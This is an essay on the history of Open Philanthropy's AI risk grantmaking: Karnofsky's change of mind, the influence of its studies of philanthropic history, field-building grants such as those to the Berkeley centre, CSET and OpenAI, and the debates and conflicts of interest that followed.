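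In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he writes that after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and began to suspect that their colleagues had no strong counterarguments and simply weren't interested. In January 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff started a short investigation. According to the write-up, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they talked to three senior computer scientists, including Russell, between February and April.

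Karnofsky's views on AI changed most after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but Russell agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. Open Philanthropy then paused its investigation to wait for a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico in early 2015. Reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that he had been wrong to think experts had unstated counterarguments. He called this the most important factor in changing his mind about AI.

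His view of the timing changed during 2015. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he thought were mostly off-the-cuff. All three advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers. He said that if he had not thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority.

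By 2016 he had also concluded that most of the causes the effective altruism community was excited about were outstanding by Open Philanthropy's own criteria, which made him more inclined to trust its members' arguments about AI. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, but he thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor. In the May 2016 post, he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

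These influences explain the choice of AI much better than the histories do. The decisions followed events in AI quite closely, and the histories gave no reason to choose AI over any other neglected subject. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was using the same patient approach for immigration policy and macroeconomic policy.

### How history made him less resistant

The histories' contribution was more general. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called learning about the history of philanthropy, and about history more broadly, "a major factor in changing my mind" about what makes any project promising. He discussed this change separately from AI.

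Karnofsky had once been pessimistic about projects without "feedback loops", meaning repeated chances to try something, see how it goes and adjust. Someone trying to prevent an accident with a technology that does not exist yet gets almost no feedback. Karnofsky's reading persuaded him that philanthropists had sometimes achieved a great deal through reasoning and foresight, with little feedback. In the longer account, he wrote that this had made him "less resistant to the arguments for working on potential risks of advanced AI".

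The histories influenced AI grantmaking indirectly, by weakening a general objection to speculative work, and AI risk was one of the causes that benefited. This probably mattered, because his old standard would have ruled out almost anything Open Philanthropy could do about transformative AI in 2016. In explaining why he relaxed it, he also cited the record of research laboratories such as Bell Labs, which worked with little competition or accountability, and how many of Jeremy Bentham's unpopular moral views now look right. He said he had not listed his reasons in order of importance, so it is unclear how much the histories contributed.

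He thought many of the success stories involved successes "fairly close to the original vision", an impression that came partly from his scan of Fleishman's casebook. The more detailed histories often show the opposite. Neither the director of the homelessness programme nor the first funder of the Federalist Society foresaw what their projects would lead to. Those cases still support patience, but they give less support to the idea that a funder can foresee which distant problem its money will help to solve.

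### Patience

Open Philanthropy's clearest direct use of history in its AI plan was to justify patient funding. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that philanthropy is especially well placed to provide steady support while fields and institutions grow. This means choosing groups largely for their leadership and mission, since they cannot promise quick results. He believed there was "ample precedent for it in the history of philanthropy" and mentioned his earlier writing on policy, which had drawn heavily on Teles and Schmitt.

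Karnofsky also thought a funder should treat a technology that might be only 20 years away as urgent, because philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results. This is a reasonable inference from slow cases such as neoliberalism. If a field needs 10 or 20 years to become useful, a funder who waits until the danger is obvious would start too late.

By 2017 the programme was giving more weight to the possibility that AI with general human abilities would arrive soon. Dewey said a major test for any project was whether it would be useful if this happened within about 20 years. He argued that building an academic field was still among the best options in that case, because doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the skills needed for safety research and could move into it much faster than newcomers could learn it.

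Open Philanthropy has been patient with the Berkeley centre. It renewed its support in January 2021 with a grant worth more than twice as much per year as the first, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Good Ventures updated the sum in April 2024, so it may not be the original one. The renewal fits the lesson from history, but funders also renew grants because they like the work.

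### Centres, workshops and fellowships

Dewey justified the programme's choice of methods by the way AI research works, without a comparable citation. A new research topic needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on it and meetings where they can compare ideas, but each of these is hard to get without the others. Outside money can pay for all of them at once. He favoured workshops at conferences because conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, and fellowships because they are a common way to support doctoral students in the field.

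Dewey did not mention the histories of philanthropy, although his own organisation had just published a report on this kind of work. The methods fit Muehlhauser's lesson, but they would have been much the same without it. At most, the report may have made Dewey and his colleagues more confident or persuaded them to spend more.

Open Philanthropy could also learn from its own recent experience. Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the 2015 grant and appeared in the same month as the early field growth report. That review was probably more useful than the history of geriatrics to someone planning another request for proposals on AI safety.

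History might have helped more with what Dewey called AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI. He said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". The field needed people who understood machine learning, international politics and technology policy, but no university department trained them, so Open Philanthropy's activities were scattered and experimental. Dewey hoped that the history of technology policy would provide lessons, but he did not mention bioethics, which had faced a similar problem around 1970, when no profession was responsible for its questions.

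Because nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future of civilisation, he proposed tracking how the fields grew to see which grants were making a difference. This restores some of the feedback that Karnofsky had once insisted on. But growth is a limited measure, as the historical cases show. Bioethics grew enormously, and people still disagree about whether it made medicine better. An AI safety field could likewise have hundreds of researchers and several conferences without making advanced AI any safer.

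### New organisations and like-minded communities

The Berkeley centre and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown both fit the lesson that funders can help create important institutions. CSET looks much like the Center for Global Development. CSET began with several years of money from one main funder, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, had been a senior government research official.

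The resemblance does not show that Open Philanthropy was copying Ed Scott, since Dewey's complaint that AI strategy had no natural academic home was reason enough to create one. But Open Philanthropy's staff knew the studies of the two Washington think tanks well, and those studies, less than three years old by then, could easily have made a large founding grant seem less risky.

Muehlhauser is the person most likely to have used the cases in this later work. He had summarised the evidence on AI timelines that Karnofsky used in 2016, and he later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. He knew the history of bioethics and the conservative legal movement from his own research and could draw on it without citing it in every grant. But he also knew about AI risk from his years at the Machine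 Intelligence Research Institute. When both backgrounds supported the same grant, he might have found it hard to say which had led him to make it.

The OpenAI grant fits the lesson about new organisations less well. OpenAI's backers had already committed $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million equalled only 3% of the money pledged and did not create the organisation. The grant is a good example of active funding, though. Dewey said it was unusual because Open Philanthropy would work closely with OpenAI instead of just paying for OpenAI's existing plans.

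Open Philanthropy's most direct use of a historical case in a funding decision concerned effective altruism. In September 2016, it published Karnofsky's view that one of the best things philanthropists can do is give open-ended support to people who deeply share their values. He cited Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* as a defence and illustration of this idea. He then said Open Philanthropy was now interested in grants to help the effective altruism community grow, and that Beckstead would lead the work.

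This mattered for AI because most of the small organisations then working on AI risk had ties to the same community. Money for student groups or career advice could therefore lead more people into AI safety without appearing as an AI grant. The effect of Teles's book seems easier to trace than that of most of the studies Open Philanthropy commissioned.

The comparison with the conservative legal movement was also a warning. The Federalist Society had gained a lot from debating people who disagreed with it, but a funder that supports people who share its values and then relies on their advice risks the echo chamber that worried Karnofsky.

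### The fear of publicity

In May 2016, almost a year before Muehlhauser published his warning based on the cases of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, Karnofsky was worried about publicity for reasons specific to AI. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had contributed to inaccurate media coverage. He thought this could lead to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

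He also thought that promoting research topics without the support of leading AI researchers could do harm. Staff had therefore asked to talk with 35 researchers outside their usual circle, and had spoken to 25 of them by the time of the post. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, so the results probably made the field look less sceptical than it was.

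The 2017 report could thus support the caution about publicity but could not have started it. Some of Muehlhauser's knowledge predated the report, since he had been talking to early advocates of molecular nanotechnology for several years. His experience with AI may even have influenced the histories. Supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent years making unusual claims that most AI researchers ignored, and Muehlhauser, a former director of the institute, might have noticed the same pattern in cryonics more readily than another historian would.

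Karnofsky's change of mind does not fit the warning very well. The attention that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* received from public figures and researchers did more to persuade him than years of private conversation. He thought its message was very similar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, but that Bostrom had put it more clearly and carefully. If he was right, the quality of the argument may matter more than whether publicity or technical work comes first.

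Open Philanthropy did not avoid publicity altogether. In 2016 it gave general support to the Future of Life Institute, which it described as a "research and outreach organization". It had been impressed with the institute's past work but had some reservations about its plans.

### Arguments over the early strategy

Some critics thought the effort was premature. In the background post, Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared working to prevent evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some forms of advanced AI might be hundreds of years away, but said he could not find a systematic argument for this view and that many other experts disagreed with it. He also acknowledged that the work might be futile, or that preventing catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy.

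Dewey argued that little would be lost in that case. If the worst outcome was a new field whose problems were easier than expected, he said, "that seems pretty good". But Karnofsky had described worse outcomes, such as the grants provoking bad regulation or turning researchers against safety work. Training more people in AI could also speed up the technology, a danger that did not arise when foundations trained geriatricians.

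The OpenAI grant is the clearest example of this problem, because OpenAI was trying to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. It became one of the leading AI developers, and a critic can reasonably say that Open Philanthropy gave money and respectability to the kind of race it feared. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel later asked Karnofsky whether he regretted the grant. In its defence, the grant was small compared with OpenAI's other funding, and the partnership gave Open Philanthropy a chance to influence an organisation that would have existed anyway. When an audience member asked Dewey whether it would be better to slow AI down, Dewey doubted that Open Philanthropy had any good way to do so, and said that some safety research could not begin until AI was more capable.

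The historical cases offered little guidance on this. Molecular nanotechnology is the closest case, since Drexler both promoted assemblers and warned about them, but nobody ever built one.

Personal ties give critics another reason for concern. In its notes to a later interview with Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and that this gave him conflicts of interest. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the career advice organisation's largest funder. Dario Amodei, one of the three advisers from 2016, co-founded Anthropic. Much of the public discussion of Open Philanthropy's AI work has therefore taken place among people closely connected to it, as happened on a smaller scale with its histories of philanthropy. These ties do not show that the early decisions were wrong, and Anthropic did not exist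 in 2016.

### The AI programme since 2020

The caution about publicity became much less important once AI risk was a public issue. Karnofsky began writing about AI for general readers on his blog, Cold Takes, and discussed it in long podcast interviews. ChatGPT made AI familiar to the general public after November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Russell signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, whose institute in Montreal had received one of Open Philanthropy's large academic grants in 2017.

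This looks like the order Muehlhauser recommended, with technical work by respected scientists first and a public campaign afterwards. But the grants deserve only a little of the credit. Russell was warning about AI before Open Philanthropy funded him, and Bengio became much more outspoken after ChatGPT appeared. The letter would almost certainly have attracted attention without either grant.

Open Philanthropy's work also moved closer to government. In 2016 Karnofsky thought regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that stage, though he was open to funding institutions that could study when it would be advisable. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes a three-part programme covering technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building. All three parts have clear forerunners in the 2016 plan, but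 policy is now one of the main subjects.

Field-building is still an explicit aim. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving would spend $10–30 million on AI and global health, with a particular interest in poorer countries. The money is for research, policy and field-building, not for developing new AI tools. Even the lower figure is more than eight times the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute. After a decade of such grants, Coefficient Giving can learn from its own record in AI and has less need of examples from the history of philanthropy.

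Coefficient Giving says in its current account of the history project that the research "continues to inform our approach", including its understanding of how funders built new fields. The account does not mention AI or connect any case with an AI grant. The statement fits what Karnofsky wrote in 2016 about his general outlook, but it adds no evidence about how the cases affected later decisions.

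A later request for historical research was much more closely connected to AI policy. In May 2023, Karnofsky offered to pay for short case studies of standards that protect the public from harmful products and company practices, including standards imposed by governments, to inform the design of AI standards. He was on leave from Open Philanthropy at the time, so this may not have been one of its own commissions. The subject was closer than most of the earlier cases to the missing histories of technical safety. The request also reflected a change since 2016, when Open Philanthropy wanted to find out how to get more people working on AI risk. By 2023, Karnofsky was asking which rules would make companies act on what those people had learned.
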